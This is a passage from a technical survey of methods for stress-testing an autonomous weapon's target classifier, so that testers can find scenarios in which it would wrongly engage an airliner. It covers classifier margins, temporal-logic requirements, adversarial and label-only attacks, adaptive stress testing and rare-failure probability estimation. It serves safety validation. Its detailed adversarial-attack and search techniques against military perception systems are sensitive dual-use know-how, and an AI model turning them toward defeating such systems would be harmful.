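| D | 14, 11, 0 | 3 | 0.95257 | 0.90515 |
| E | 14, 13, 0 | 1 | 0.73106 | 0.46212 |

Measured by logit margin, run C is halfway from run A to a wrong label, but its softmax margin has fallen by only 0.005. Almost all of the drop in softmax margin comes in the second half of the way. If the supplier's software rounds confidences to two decimals, runs A, B and C all have a top confidence of 1.00 and the plateau returns. Even without that rounding, standard single-precision arithmetic makes the top confidence exactly 1 once the logit margin passes about 17.

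Testers can often recover the logit margin from the softmax confidences. Dividing one confidence by another cancels their shared denominator, so the natural logarithm of p(y)/p(j) equals z(y) − z(j). In run C the bomber's confidence is 0.00247, and the logarithm of 0.99753/0.00247 is 6. Rounding the bomber's confidence to 0.00 would make this calculation impossible, so a buyer who cannot get logits should at least ask for unrounded confidences for every class.

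The harm from levelling off also depends on the optimiser. CMA-ES and Nelder-Mead use only the ranking of runs, and 0.99975 ranks below 0.99999 just as 9 ranks below 12. Simulated annealing also uses the size of the difference. If testers tune it to the large changes near the boundary, it will move among runs A, B and C almost at random.

### Which rival class matters

The usual margin treats all wrong classes alike. Mistaking an airliner for a cargo aircraft is an error, but it would not lead the weapon to fire. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) distinguishes untargeted testing, which looks for any change of label, from targeted testing, which moves towards the boundary with one chosen class.

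A weapon test falls between the two, because the search succeeds if the classifier picks any class that the weapon may attack. A suitable hostile margin is the highest logit among the classes it may not attack minus the highest logit among those it may. Suppose the weapon may attack bombers but not airliners or cargo aircraft. If the logits are 14 for airliner, 13 for cargo aircraft and 5 for bomber, the usual margin is 1 and the hostile margin is 9. A search that minimizes the usual margin would probably use its budget finding airliners misclassified as cargo aircraft.

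A classifier's general confusion is a poor measure of how close it is to changing its label. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) studies two objectives, one that rewards low confidence and one that rewards a small gap between the top two classes. They can rank the same images differently. An image with class confidences of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 shows more confusion than one with 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, but the second is closer to a change of label because its top two classes are 0.01 apart rather than 0.04.

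The weapon may also engage only if the hostile class leads by some minimum amount. The invented weapon in the previous section needed a hostile score above 0.9. When only two classes are in contention, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a ratio of 9, which gives a logit lead of ln 9, or about 2.2. The search should then aim for a hostile margin of −2.2, not zero. An attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 has a setting for this. As Dreossi and colleagues present it, the attack minimises the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, and this objective stops decreasing once the target class leads by a chosen amount, κ, which would be 2.2 here.

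### The margin inside a temporal formula

The simulator records the classifier's margin for every camera frame, so "margin greater than 0" is a predicate like "distance greater than 5" and can replace the yes-or-no signal "not engaging" in the weapon's requirement. When the object is an airliner, the requirement becomes "always, margin greater than 0", and its robustness is the lowest margin in the run.

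That minimum makes a single bad frame decisive. Many weapons would presumably ignore one, because their trackers wait for a label to persist. Suppose a weapon acts only after three hostile frames in a row. The matching requirement is that every stretch of three frames contains at least one with a positive margin. Its score takes the highest margin in each stretch and then the lowest of those:

| Run | Margins in five frames | Lowest margin | Score with the three-frame rule |
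|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9, 7, 1, 8, 9 | 1 | 8 |
| G | 4, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |

The plain minimum leads the search towards run F, where one frame nearly went wrong and the rest were safe, while the three-frame rule leads it towards run G, where the margin stayed fairly low throughout. Testers should therefore copy the weapon's persistence rule into the formula, because otherwise the search will tend to produce flickers that the tracker filters out.

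If the supplier reveals no scores, testers could build a predicate from a network of their own. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a pretrained network converts images. Its predicate measures how far the current image's embedding is from those of reference images. In an example with a robot gripper, the rule requires the scene to keep resembling pictures of an object that the gripper is not holding. Three of the four frames pass, but the last scores −0.019, so the run violates the rule. Kapoor and colleagues designed this method to raise alarms during operation. As a search objective for testing a weapon, it would measure how similar an airliner is to a bomber in the tester's network, which may differ from their similarity in the weapon's classifier.

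### Temporal logics for perception

Signal temporal logic assumes a fixed set of signals, but the number of objects in a camera's view changes. Dokhanchi, Fainekos and colleagues introduced timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) in 2018 to handle this. A TQTL formula can refer to every object in a frame, store a time, and use the same object's class and confidence in later frames.

Arizona State University's patent *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* sets out the logic's scoring rules. Comparing classes, as in "the label is cyclist", gives only a true-or-false result because there is no natural distance between a cyclist and a car, but comparing confidences can give a finite number. One example formula requires either that an object be labelled a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 over a span of five frames, or that a pedestrian identified with confidence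 above 0.6 be less than 40 pixels away.

Because of this mixture, the wording of a requirement decides whether the search has a slope. Compare two ways of protecting an airliner:

- The weapon never labels the object a bomber with confidence above 0.9. While the label is "airliner", the class comparison alone makes the requirement true, so every such frame scores plus infinity.
- The weapon always labels the object an airliner with confidence above 0.6. While the label is "airliner", the score is the confidence minus 0.6, which falls as the classifier becomes less sure.

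Testers can search on the second version and check the results against the first. Every run that breaks the first also breaks the second, which is stricter because low confidence alone is enough to break it. The second version still relies on softmax confidence, which levels off, and it uses only the confidence of the winning class. If "airliner" gets 0.65, the remaining 0.35 could belong entirely to "bomber" or be spread over a dozen harmless classes.

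*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), which can also express how objects overlap and move in space. One of its requirements is that the system classify each new object within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. The paper connects this requirement to the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, in which sensors detected the pedestrian but the system never settled on one class. A weapon tester could use the same requirement, since an object whose label keeps changing is an obvious candidate for a wrong engagement.

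STPL formulas are only true or false, however, so testers can use them to detect a failure but not to guide a search towards it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that it would be easy to store several classes for each object, with a probability for each. A formula could then compare the probability of "airliner" directly with that of "bomber". Testers would still have to add numerical scoring rules to turn that comparison into a margin.

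Checking such formulas takes little time compared with running a simulator. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) monitored an object detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. One rule required any object detected away from the image's edges with confidence above 0.8 to have appeared in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. With ten objects in view, checking took about half a millisecond per frame. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects a formula compares at once, so short formulas are less likely to become slow in crowded scenes.

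Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) also used a true-or-false detection signal in actual falsification, in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. They required a simulated car's camera system to detect any visible obstacle within a set time. They first ran 195 tests covering combinations of speeds, car models and colours, and a third of them (65) violated the requirement. Simulated annealing, starting from the remaining cases with the lowest robustness, then found 8 more violations within a limit of 300 extra simulations. They did not run a random search for comparison.

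Their images suggest why. With a white car and a pedestrian in white trousers, the detector found the pedestrian and missed the car. When only the car model changed, it found the car and missed the pedestrian. A margin cannot fall smoothly from one car model to another because there are no models in between. For a weapon, aircraft type and paint scheme are also discrete choices, so testers could cover their combinations first, then use the margin to search over glare, angle and distance within the most promising ones.

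### Guided search against random search

The most useful recent comparison is *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, in which Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors that help a robot find screws on used laptops. All three used YOLOv11, a network that draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence. The search added a soft-edged patch of colour to a photograph and varied the patch's position, size, spread and colour.

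NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm, searched for patches that minimized three quantities at once: the confidence in the correct class, the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and the strength and extent of the patch. Uniform random search drew patches from the same ranges. Both methods had ten runs per image, with 20,000 evaluations per run. Each NSGA-II run ended with 40 patches. A patch counted as a failure if the detector missed an object, gave it the wrong class, misplaced its box or made conflicting detections.

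| Detector's training data | Images tested | Failing patches, guided | Failure rate, guided | Failure rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 331 | 34,880 of 132,400 | 26.3% | 9.9% |
| Screws and other objects | 400 | 37,288 of 160,000 | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| The same, with screw fixtures | 71 | 2,941 of 28,400 | 10.4% | 1.5% |

These images came from the detectors' own training data. In a second experiment, on 25 images that none of the detectors had trained on, the rates for guided search were 42.9, 37.3 and 15.2 per cent, against 24.3, 11.8 and 0.7 per cent for random search. In both experiments, guided search had its largest relative advantage on the detector hardest to fool, where its rate was 7 times that of random search in the first experiment and about 22 times in the second. This is encouraging for weapon testing, where failures should be even rarer, but the evidence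 is limited to three detectors from one workshop.

It is unclear how much of the advantage came from the confidence objective. Isaku and colleagues used it alongside two other objectives, and they measured confidence in the correct class without subtracting a rival's. Wrong classes made up about two-thirds of the failures for the first detector but only about a third for the last, where misplaced boxes were more common. For the last detector, 91 per cent of the patches that caused no failure changed the confidence by 0.01 or less. Guidance still worked on that detector, perhaps because NSGA-II mainly ranks candidates and can use tiny differences, or perhaps because the box overlap guided the search.

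Each method also made 160 million detector calls, from ten runs of 20,000 evaluations on each of 802 images. That is feasible when a call processes one photograph, but nobody could run a full engagement simulation that often. The results are therefore weak evidence about a search limited to a few hundred simulation runs.

For a weapon, the objective would need to treat missed detections differently. Isaku and colleagues set the confidence to zero when the detector reports no object of the correct class, because a missed screw is a failure for their robot. But failing to detect an airliner would not cause a weapon to attack it, and under the same rule the search would get its best scores by hiding the airliner from the detector. Testers should treat frames without a detection as safe for this requirement and use the hostile margin in the others.

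The study also shows the risk of relying on stand-in classifiers, including an ensemble of them. Patches developed on the first detector caused failures in 42.9 per cent of cases on that detector, 16.6 per cent on the second and 0.8 per cent on the third. All three had the same architecture and task, and differed mainly in their training data.

*Can AI Detect Life?* (2026) provides another comparison, with a much smaller query budget, using classifiers meant to recognise self-replicating programs. Within 300 queries, greedy hill climbing drove some classifiers to high confidence, while a random walk reached average best confidences of only 28.7 and 19.3 per cent in two settings. The high confidence was often misplaced, even in classifiers that were accurate on ordinary test data, so a search for higher confidence can end at an input that the classifier confidently misclassifies.

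*SRAW-Attack* (2026) comes closest to a weapon's task. It uses MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten vehicle types published by the US defence research agency DARPA. With full access to eight networks, Carlini and Wagner's margin-based attack succeeded on 69.6 per cent of images on average. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the network's gradient, succeeded on 73.0 per cent, and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, on 69.8 per cent. The margin objective had no visible advantage over the other two guided attacks. These figures don't measure how often a random change would have worked.

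### From gradient attacks to query searches

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published DeepFool in 2016, slightly before Carlini and Wagner's attack. DeepFool assumes that the classifier's logits change at constant rates around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary under that assumption, and repeats until the label changes. The size of the total change is an estimate of the original image's distance to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner instead use a standard optimiser to minimise the size of the change plus a weighted margin term.

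Both methods are now mostly baselines. To measure how well a classifier resists small pixel changes, researchers commonly use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020. It combines several attacks, including one that minimises boundary distance and one that needs only the classifier's scores. The algorithms have changed, but researchers still use the margin as an objective. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes score-based attacks as minimising a margin loss, without access to the network's internals, until the loss turns negative or the query budget runs out.

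Searches that need only the classifier's scores suit simulator testing better than gradient methods do. A gradient method must calculate how the margin changes with each setting the tester controls, and most simulators cannot supply the gradient of an image with respect to fog or aircraft heading. A score-based search can vary those settings directly. Suppliers may add defences that interfere with score-based attacks, and these could also mislead a tester, so a test version of the software should return its true scores.

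Other methods search the latent space of an image generator, the internal settings that control what the picture shows. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes how these methods move towards an ambiguous region between classes while trying to keep the image plausible. They produce a wider range of appearances than pixel changes do, but the resulting image may no longer show an airliner.

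### When the tester sees only the label

If a supplier reveals only the label, testers can still measure boundary distance, because it depends only on where the label changes. In the earlier toy example, a single disturbance x causes an error when it exceeds 4. If the label is right at x = 0 and wrong at x = 6, the tester tries the midpoint, 3. The label is right there, so the boundary lies between 3 and 6. The label is wrong at the next midpoint, 4.5, so the boundary lies between 3 and 4.5. Ten such queries locate the boundary to within 0.006.

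When there are several disturbances, the tester chooses a direction, such as equal parts glare and haze, and finds how far the conditions must move in that direction before the label changes. That distance is a graded score computed only from yes-or-no answers. If the label changes at 4 for glare alone but at 2.5 for the mixture, the optimiser refines the mixture. RayS, a label-only attack, uses this method. Other methods start from a misclassified input and move along the boundary, looking for points closer to the original.

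The drawback is the number of queries. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that RayS needed an average of 207 queries per image to make ResNet-50, a standard network, give any wrong label, and succeeded on 94.4 per cent of CIFAR-100 images. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label on larger ImageNet pictures, RayS succeeded less than 13 per cent of the time, even with hundreds of queries. A weapon test is harder than producing any wrong label, but easier than producing a particular one if many classes count as hostile.

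*Latent Danger Zone* also presents its own method, which succeeded on 97.8 per cent of images in the easier test with only 2.2 queries per image. It achieves this by distilling knowledge, before the attack begins, about where networks' attention falls, and the query count does not include that work. On one newer type of network, the method produced a chosen wrong label for only 64 per cent of images, with an average of 60 queries.

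For a weapon, the search time depends on what counts as a query. If each query is a five-minute simulation of a whole engagement, 207 queries take about 17 hours for a single starting scene. If the tester can render one frame and pass it to the classifier, the same 207 queries may take seconds. Single-frame testing finds only wrong labels, so the tester must then run the full simulation to see whether the weapon fires.

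Boundary search also needs at least one wrong label to start from. If no direction within the allowed range produces one, every distance is unknown and the objective is flat again. Bisection assumes that the label changes only once along the line, so it can miss a small pocket of errors between two correct results. Random sensor noise can also give the same conditions different labels on different runs. Testers can fix the simulator's random seed, which gives a boundary for only one pattern of noise, or repeat each query and take the majority label, which multiplies the number of simulator runs.

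## Searching on the yes-or-no outcome alone

A search that follows a margin or a distance can improve its score without bringing the weapon any closer to firing. For example, it might lower an airliner's margin by producing brief mislabels that the tracker discards. A bad enough score can be worse than no score. On one of the ARCH-COMP gear requirements, ATheNA's search with a hand-written score did worse than uniform random search.

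The alternative is to search on the true outcome and make the search more efficient by exploring better. The outcome cannot mislead the search, because it is the event testers want to find, but it gives no direction until the first failure is found.

### Adaptive stress testing

The best-developed method of this kind is adaptive stress testing (AST), which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out in full. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the program controls the environment. At each step t the simulator is in a state s(t), and the program picks a disturbance x(t), such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft. Testers supply the probability p of each disturbance in each state. If E is the set of failure states and the run ends at step T, the problem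 is to

maximise p(x(0) | s(0)) × p(x(1) | s(1)) × … × p(x(T−1) | s(T−1)), subject to s(T) being in E.

In words, AST looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. For a weapon, E would contain every state in which it has engaged an airliner. The likelihood matters because a search can make almost any system fail if it may use absurd conditions. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for anyone to avoid it. (Whether the likeliest failures are also representative depends on how realistic the probabilities are.)

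Reinforcement learning works with rewards, so AST turns the constraint into one:

| Moment in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | A constant, zero or above |
| The run ends without a failure | Minus the miss distance, or a large negative constant if there is no such distance |
| Any earlier step | log p(x(t) \| s(t)) |

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the last row favours likely sequences. The gap between the first two rows must be large enough for an improbable failure to score higher than a probable safe run. Once AST has found a failure, it searches only for a likelier one and ignores severity, which suits wrong engagements because they have no degrees of severity.

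The miss distance is optional, but users of AST often include it. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, use one for a car and for a pole balanced on a cart. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) also includes one in its reward. The best-known application is ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, where a failure meant two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Koren and colleagues list this example as using no distance, but the reward in Lee and colleagues' fuller account includes one, so the example is not clear evidence that AST works without one.

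The ACAS X work does show how to test software when the developers supply a program whose internal state the testers cannot read or set. Lee and colleagues had AST choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same run, so testers can replay any failure. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot adjust a disturbance slightly. It can only keep the early seeds of a promising run and vary the later ones.

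Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of the choices that begin a run. At each branch, it scores every option by adding the option's average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks as the search tries that option more often. It follows the option with the highest score, and it completes the rest of each run with random choices.

A variant called differential AST runs two systems in parallel and searches for the most likely failure that occurs in one but not the other. Testers could use it after a software update to find scenarios in which the new version engages an airliner and the old one does not.

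### When likelihood leads away from failure

Suppose a weapon engages an airliner only if a disturbance stays at 2 or more for ten steps in a row. The disturbance follows a standard normal distribution, so each step at a value x costs x²/2 in log-likelihood compared with no disturbance. With a penalty of 100,000 for a safe ending and no miss distance, four runs score as follows:

| Disturbance | Likelihood term | Ending | Total |
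|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| 2 for five steps, then none | −10 | −100,000 | −100,010 |
| 2 for nine steps, then none | −18 | −100,000 | −100,018 |
| 2 for all ten steps | −20 | 0 | −20 |

The failure scores best by a wide margin, but the safe runs are in the wrong order, because the run that came within one step of failure has the lowest total. A program that has not yet found a failure would learn from these scores to leave the weapon undisturbed. A distance term would correct the order. If it subtracted another 1,000 for every missing step, the undisturbed run would drop to −110,000 and the nine-step run only to −101,018.

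Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, describe this problem for any mature system, since such a system fails only after a series of unlikely events. One remedy is to switch off the likelihood term until the search has found a failure. The safe runs then tie, which is still a plateau but at least not a slope in the wrong direction. (Anyone who copies the reward should check its signs. Koren and Kochenderfer's general formula has a minus sign before the logarithm, which would reward unlikely disturbances, although the version in their experiment is correct.)

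### The crosswalk experiment

Their experiment tested whether a search could work without using the distance. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian tries to cross, and a collision counts as a failure. At each step the search sets six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions.

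Koren and Kochenderfer compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, and with Go-Explore, an algorithm developed for video games that give almost no reward along the way. They ran each method for 100 iterations with batches of 500.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance term | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian's starting distance from the centre of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
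| Steps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 100 of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Found failures | None | None |
| Tree search | Found failures | Found failures | None |
| Go-Explore | Found failures | Found failures | Found failures |

Besides the difference in the distance term, the pedestrian starts closer at the easy level, and the average disturbance is enough to cause a collision, so the likelihood term itself leads the search towards failure. The drop from easy to medium therefore doesn't show how much the distance term contributed.

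Comparing the medium and hard levels is cleaner, because only the number of steps changes. The extra difficulty may come partly from independent random pushes cancelling out. Over 100 short steps, they change the pedestrian's speed about 30 per cent less than over 50 steps twice as long. The comparison doesn't include uniform random search, so it doesn't show how rare the failures were to begin with.

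Go-Explore keeps a pool of cells. Each cell is identified by a step number and the rounded disturbance at that step, and it stores the sequence of disturbances that led there. Each new run picks a cell, replays its stored sequence to return to exactly the same point, and explores from there with uniform random disturbances. Any new cell joins the pool, and a better-scoring or shorter route to an existing cell replaces the stored one. Go-Explore favours cells with high estimated rewards and cells it has rarely visited. The rarity bonus falls from 0.3 for a cell seen once to 0.03 for one seen 100 times.

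Because Go-Explore returns to states it has already reached, it doesn't have to repeat a long run of lucky choices. Its cell labels contain nothing about the system under test, though, so a run in which the weapon had started tracking an airliner could share a cell with one in which it had ignored the aircraft. If testers can log the weapon's mode, they could add it to the label. Go-Explore would then keep the first run to reach each mode, and testers wouldn't have to rank the modes by how close they are to a wrong engagement.

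The last phase, backward refinement, searches for a more likely version of a known failure. It trains a neural network to choose disturbances starting from the final step of the failing run, then from the step before, and so on back to the start. Near the end of the run a collision is only a few choices away, so the network regularly receives the reward it learns from. This phase produced likelier failures for every method that had found any. On the medium level, the refined tree search still found likelier failures than the refined Go-Explore, so Go-Explore's advantage was in finding failures over a long horizon. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) applies the backward method to more detailed simulators, again using only the failure signal and the likelihood of each step.

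Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, also grow a tree, but over possible test environments. Each test changes part of an earlier run and simulates only that part again, so it takes less computation. The method can work with no knowledge of the domain, and it outperformed the alternatives on a simulated car with a neural-network controller. It can use standard motion planners such as rapidly exploring random trees, but Lee and colleagues caution that such planners need a measure of how close two states are, which is hard to choose when a state mixes different kinds of quantity.

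### Covering combinations

Many conditions in a weapon test are choices from a list, such as the type of aircraft or whether jamming is on. Combinatorial coverage plans the runs so that every combination of a few of these choices occurs at least once. With two options for each of three conditions, four runs cover every pair:

| Run | Aircraft | Weather | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airliner | Clear | Off |
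| 2 | Airliner | Haze | On |
| 3 | Cargo aircraft | Clear | On |
| 4 | Cargo aircraft | Haze | Off |

If the weapon fires on any airliner in haze, run 2 will trigger the failure. If it fires on an airliner in haze only when jamming is off, none of the four runs will trigger the failure, and testers need to cover triples, which here means running all eight combinations. With more conditions, covering only some combinations reduces the number of runs much more. Ten conditions with four options each have 1,048,576 combinations, but any three of them have only 64, so a plan that covers every triple needs at least 64 runs and in practice somewhat more.

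This method uses neither robustness nor any other objective. Its guarantee holds only if the combination always causes the failure. If sensor noise makes the weapon fire in only one of every 50 runs of that combination, a single run will probably miss the failure.

Testers can treat continuous conditions in a similar way by dividing the input space into cells. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, measure coverage as the logarithm of the number of cells visited divided by the logarithm of the total. This figure can be much larger than the fraction of cells visited. Ten inputs with ten bins each make 10 billion cells, so a search that visits 10,000 of them has a coverage of 0.4, although that is only one cell in a million.

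A search that visited every cell would find any deterministic failure whose region contains a whole cell, but 10 billion cells are too many to visit. Adimoolam and colleagues accept that choosing empty cells at random may be inefficient, so their algorithm still uses robustness to decide which regions to sample more and to search within them.

### Learning an automaton of the system

Black-box checking uses earlier runs to model the system as a Mealy machine, a chart of states in which the current state and the input determine the next state and the output. A program called a model checker searches the chart for a path that violates the requirement, and testers run that path on the real system. If the violation doesn't occur there, the method uses the run to correct the chart. When the chart contains no violation, the method looks for any input for which the chart and the system give different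 outputs.

Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, built a tool called FalCAuN on this method. Robustness enters only in the search for disagreements, and a second version replaces it there with random inputs. Waga tested both on the automatic transmission model and compared them with Breach. The table gives the average number of requirements violated over ten repetitions:

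| Requirements | Pure random sampling | FalCAuN, random | FalCAuN, robustness with a genetic algorithm | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 on staying in a gear after shifting into it | 0 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 on a minimum speed in third gear | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2 |
| 9 on speed before and at a set time | 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 2.6 |

Robustness added nothing on the gear requirements, where the learned model was enough, and helped a little on the purely numerical speed requirements. The comparison with Breach is less certain, because FalCAuN chose from only four settings of throttle and brake while Breach could use any value in the range. This restriction may have made failures easier to find. The time limits also differed, with four hours in total for FalCAuN and 15 minutes per requirement for Breach.

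FalCAuN can reuse its chart for other requirements. With the genetic algorithm, it took about 3 minutes to find violations whether it was checking 2 variants of one speed rule or 18, while Breach's time rose from 3 minutes to 12. Reusing the chart could also save time in testing a weapon with separate rules for many protected classes.

The method depends on outputs that vary during safe runs. The gear is visible at every moment, so each run adds detail to the chart. If a weapon's only recorded output is whether it engages, every safe run produces the same output throughout. The simplest chart that fits has a single state that never engages, and the model checker will find nothing wrong with it. Testers would also have to record the label, the track status or the mode. Standard black-box checking also assumes that the same input always produces the same output. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking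 via Active MDP Learning* (2023) extends it to systems with random behaviour.

### Searching for boundaries between behaviours

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, is the example closest to military practice. The laboratory deployed it at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport. Its purpose fits current US guidance, since the Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems includes adversarial testing among its methods (DoD, 2025).

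RAPT looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues demonstrated it on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to reach a goal and return before its battery ran out (*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, 2017). The search moved three obstacles and received two yes-or-no scores, for completing the mission and for returning safely. It fitted a statistical model to past results and placed new runs where the predicted result changed steeply and the prediction was uncertain. It then picked out neighbouring scenarios with different results, which show testers what small change in the scenario changed the outcome.

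On an artificial test problem with discrete scores, the search covered nearly all of the boundary in under half the runs that evenly spread sampling needed. Adding a third input greatly increased the number of runs.

Random noise can make yes-or-no scores unreliable. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added drift to an underwater vehicle's navigation, so the same scenario could succeed in one run and fail in the next. As the drift grew, the boundaries based on yes-or-no scores blurred until they separated success from failure no better than chance. Boundaries based on continuous measures, such as the distance to a waypoint, stayed just as sharp. Although they designed their tool to work without a single robustness score, they therefore recommend graded measures when the system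 is noisy, as a weapon's sensors are.

Repeating runs is another way to deal with noise. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) searches for pairs of neighbouring states, one that a driving model can recover from and one that it can't. Recovery means staying in lane for at least 12.5 seconds, which is a pure pass-or-fail test. When the search finds a pair, it runs each state three more times.

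Like the label-only search for a classifier's boundary, these methods cannot start refining until the runs have produced both outcomes. If every run so far is safe, testers could still look for boundaries between other behaviours, such as tracking the airliner and ignoring it, and concentrate further runs near them.

### Language models that propose tests

A language model can suggest a test from the meaning of the requirement, before any run has produced a score. The tool in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* still uses robustness, because its prompt lists earlier inputs with their scores and asks for an input that scores lower. But on six of 21 requirements, its first simulation found a violation in every trial, before there were any scores to use. For "speed stays below 120", one model's reasoning was that a violation needed full throttle and no brake.

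In a separate test, naming the inputs and stating the requirement in the prompt cut the average number of simulations a small model needed to break the speed limit from 25.2 to 1.4. The model failed to break the limit in one trial out of ten when the prompt contained only numbered inputs and scores, and in none when it included the extra information.

The results on discrete requirements are mixed. The main model broke the rules for second and third gear within about two simulations on average, but never broke the rules for first and fourth gear in ten trials of up to 100 simulations each. The paper attributes this to the plateau in robustness and suggests telling the model how engine speed determines the gear. For a weapon, the equivalent would be a description of how the classifier and tracker work. A model could then propose a scenario such as an airliner that descends off its usual route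 with a faulty transponder. It would probably be better at suggesting failures that people have already written about than ones caused by quirks of a particular neural network.

### What a single run can reveal

The obvious objection to all of this is cost. If failures occur in one run out of 100,000, nearly every run gives the answer that testers already expected. Information theory puts a number on this. The average information in a yes-or-no result with probability p, measured in bits, is

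−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A yes-or-no result with even odds gives 1 bit of information. If the chance of failure is one in 100,000, a run gives about 0.00018 bits on average, so it takes about 5,500 runs to learn as much as from one even-odds result. If testers draw runs independently at that failure rate, they need about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. At five minutes each, those runs would take almost three years on one machine, or about 25 hours on 1,000 machines.

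Exploration helps because a search doesn't have to draw conditions with their real probabilities, so it can make failures more common than they are in use. If it raises the failure rate from one in 100,000 to one in 100, each run gives about 450 times as much information. Recording modes and labels adds information that the final outcome leaves out. But if 100,000 scenarios are equally plausible, only one fails and nothing else distinguishes them, even the best search will need about 50,000 runs on average to find the failure.

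The search needs far fewer runs after the first failure. Testers can then try conditions between the failing run and a safe one, where failure and safety are about equally likely and each run gives close to one bit of information. A surrogate is therefore most useful before the first failure, and testers can drop it afterward.

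## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

A search that finds a weapon firing on an airliner shows that the failure can happen, but not whether to expect it once in a hundred encounters or once in a billion. The Department of Defense directive asks for an acceptable probability of unintended engagements, so a test should arguably estimate that probability. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that this goal includes the other search goals, because a method that estimates the probability also finds failures, including the most likely ones.

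When testers estimate how often a failure occurs, a surrogate objective only decides where they spend their runs. They then weight each result by how likely its conditions are in use, which cancels the surrogate's influence on the estimate when averaged over unlimited repetitions. A bad surrogate still wastes runs, and a single test with a limited budget can produce an estimate that is far too low but looks precise.

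### The estimator and its variance

Let p(x) be the operational distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if the weapon fires on the airliner under conditions x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability P is the average of f over conditions drawn from p. Plain sampling estimates P by drawing n sets of conditions from p and taking the share that fail. When P is small, the relative error of this estimate (its standard deviation divided by P) is about 1/√(nP), so a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100/P runs. In the toy example, where a wrong engagement occurs when x exceeds 4, P is 3.17 in 100,000 and the estimate requires about 3.2 million runs. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, give the same rule in powers of ten, with a probability of 10^−r requiring about 10^(r+2) runs.

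Importance sampling draws the conditions from another distribution q, called the proposal, and gives each run a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). Conditions that q makes a thousand times more common than they are in use count for a thousandth. The estimate is the average of f(x) × w(x) over the n runs. Its expected value is P for any q that gives some probability to every condition that can cause a failure. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, write its variance as

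(1/n) × (∫ f(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx − P²).

The integral becomes very large if q is tiny somewhere that failures occur.

In the toy example, the margin has already shown that failures begin at x = 4, so testers could draw x from a normal distribution centred on 4 with standard deviation 1. Half the draws then fail, and the weight simplifies to e^(8 − 4x). Four draws might give:

| x | Wrong engagement? | Weight, per 100,000 | Contribution, per 100,000 |
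|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | No | 111.4 | 0 |
| 4.2 | Yes | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 4.5 | Yes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5.1 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 |

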